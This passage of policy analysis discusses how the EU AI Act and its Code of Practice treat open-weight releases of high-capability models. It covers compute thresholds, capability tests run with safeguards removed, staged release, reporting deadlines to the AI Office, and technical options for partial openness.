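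| Built-in safeguards | Results against users who could only send requests | Tests against people who modify the weights |
| Misuse | Logs of what users attempted | An estimate for users whom nobody monitors |
| Comparison with other models | Comparisons from 2027 | A comparison with what people can already download in 2028 |
| Safety margin | A margin set when it could withdraw the model | A larger margin, because it no longer can |

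The Code has a shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. The company might try to use this shortcut for the published version, because it would have the same benchmark scores as the service. The company would probably fail, because it must also show that it foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise. Publishing the weights clearly creates one, since users can remove the safeguards and run the model unobserved.

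Some of the new comparisons may favour the company. By 2028, other developers may have published stronger models, so its own release would add little risk. That alone wouldn't remove the classification. Article 52(5) lets a provider request reassessment only if the Commission designated its model, and the Act has no equivalent for a model that entered the upper tier through its training compute. The company would keep its duties but might find them easier to meet.

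The company has five business days after confirming the updated report to give it to the AI Office, so it could confirm the report on a Monday, publish the weights on Tuesday and send the report on Friday.

### Ways to take release into account

A lower compute threshold for open releases would respond most directly to the charge of leniency. A threshold of 5×10^24 FLOP would cover three of the eight capable models listed earlier as below the current one. It would still miss DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is about as good as one of those three. More efficient training would also let capable models fall below this threshold just as quickly as the current one.

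The Commission may not be able to introduce a separate threshold for open models alone. It can adjust the existing threshold by delegated act, and recital 111 lets it consider how a developer will place a model on the market. But the threshold exists to identify models whose capabilities match the most advanced ones, and publishing a model doesn't make it more capable. A provider could argue in court that a separate threshold changes the definition of systemic risk, which only Parliament and the Council can do. A separate threshold would also be awkward to apply at the start of training, when many developers haven't decided how to release the model.

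A capability test would avoid the problem of efficient training. The Commission can already add benchmarks to the trigger. For open releases, it could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since some people will use that version. Critics usually object that capability tests come too late, because nobody can test a model before it exists. This matters less for published weights, because the important deadline is the release rather than the start of training.

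Choosing the test is difficult. Casper and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on testers' methods and settings, and that trying every kind of attack would take too much computing power. A failed attack also proves little, since another might have worked. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments. Such a test can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but not that it is safe.

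Staged release needs the least new law. A provider first offers the model to a small group or as a service, watches what happens, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. The Code already lists this as an example of a safety measure, including the option of "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The company in the example did much the same.

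There are also technical ways to go part of the way towards openness. Casper and colleagues describe three:

- The provider can publish part of the model and keep the rest on its own servers. This slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing part.
- It can tie the model to particular secure chips, which many smaller developers and users don't have.
- It can publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the step that prepares users' inputs. Existing methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than those above the line.

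For the largest models, offering the model as an ordinary service for a period is therefore the realistic option. The provider won't learn what happens when someone modifies the weights, because users of the service can only send requests. It can learn some of this by letting selected users train the model further on its servers and observing the results. A developer that lives on grants may also be unable to afford to run a service.

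Staged release works only if someone checks the results before the final stage, and the AI Office may not see them in time. The Commission could fix this without changing the threshold by asking for the updated report a few weeks before the weights go public. The delay would be a minor inconvenience for most developers, and it would give the Office its only chance to object while it could still prevent the release. This arrangement would still not cover models below the threshold, so it would also need a capability test to catch a strong open model trained with little compute.
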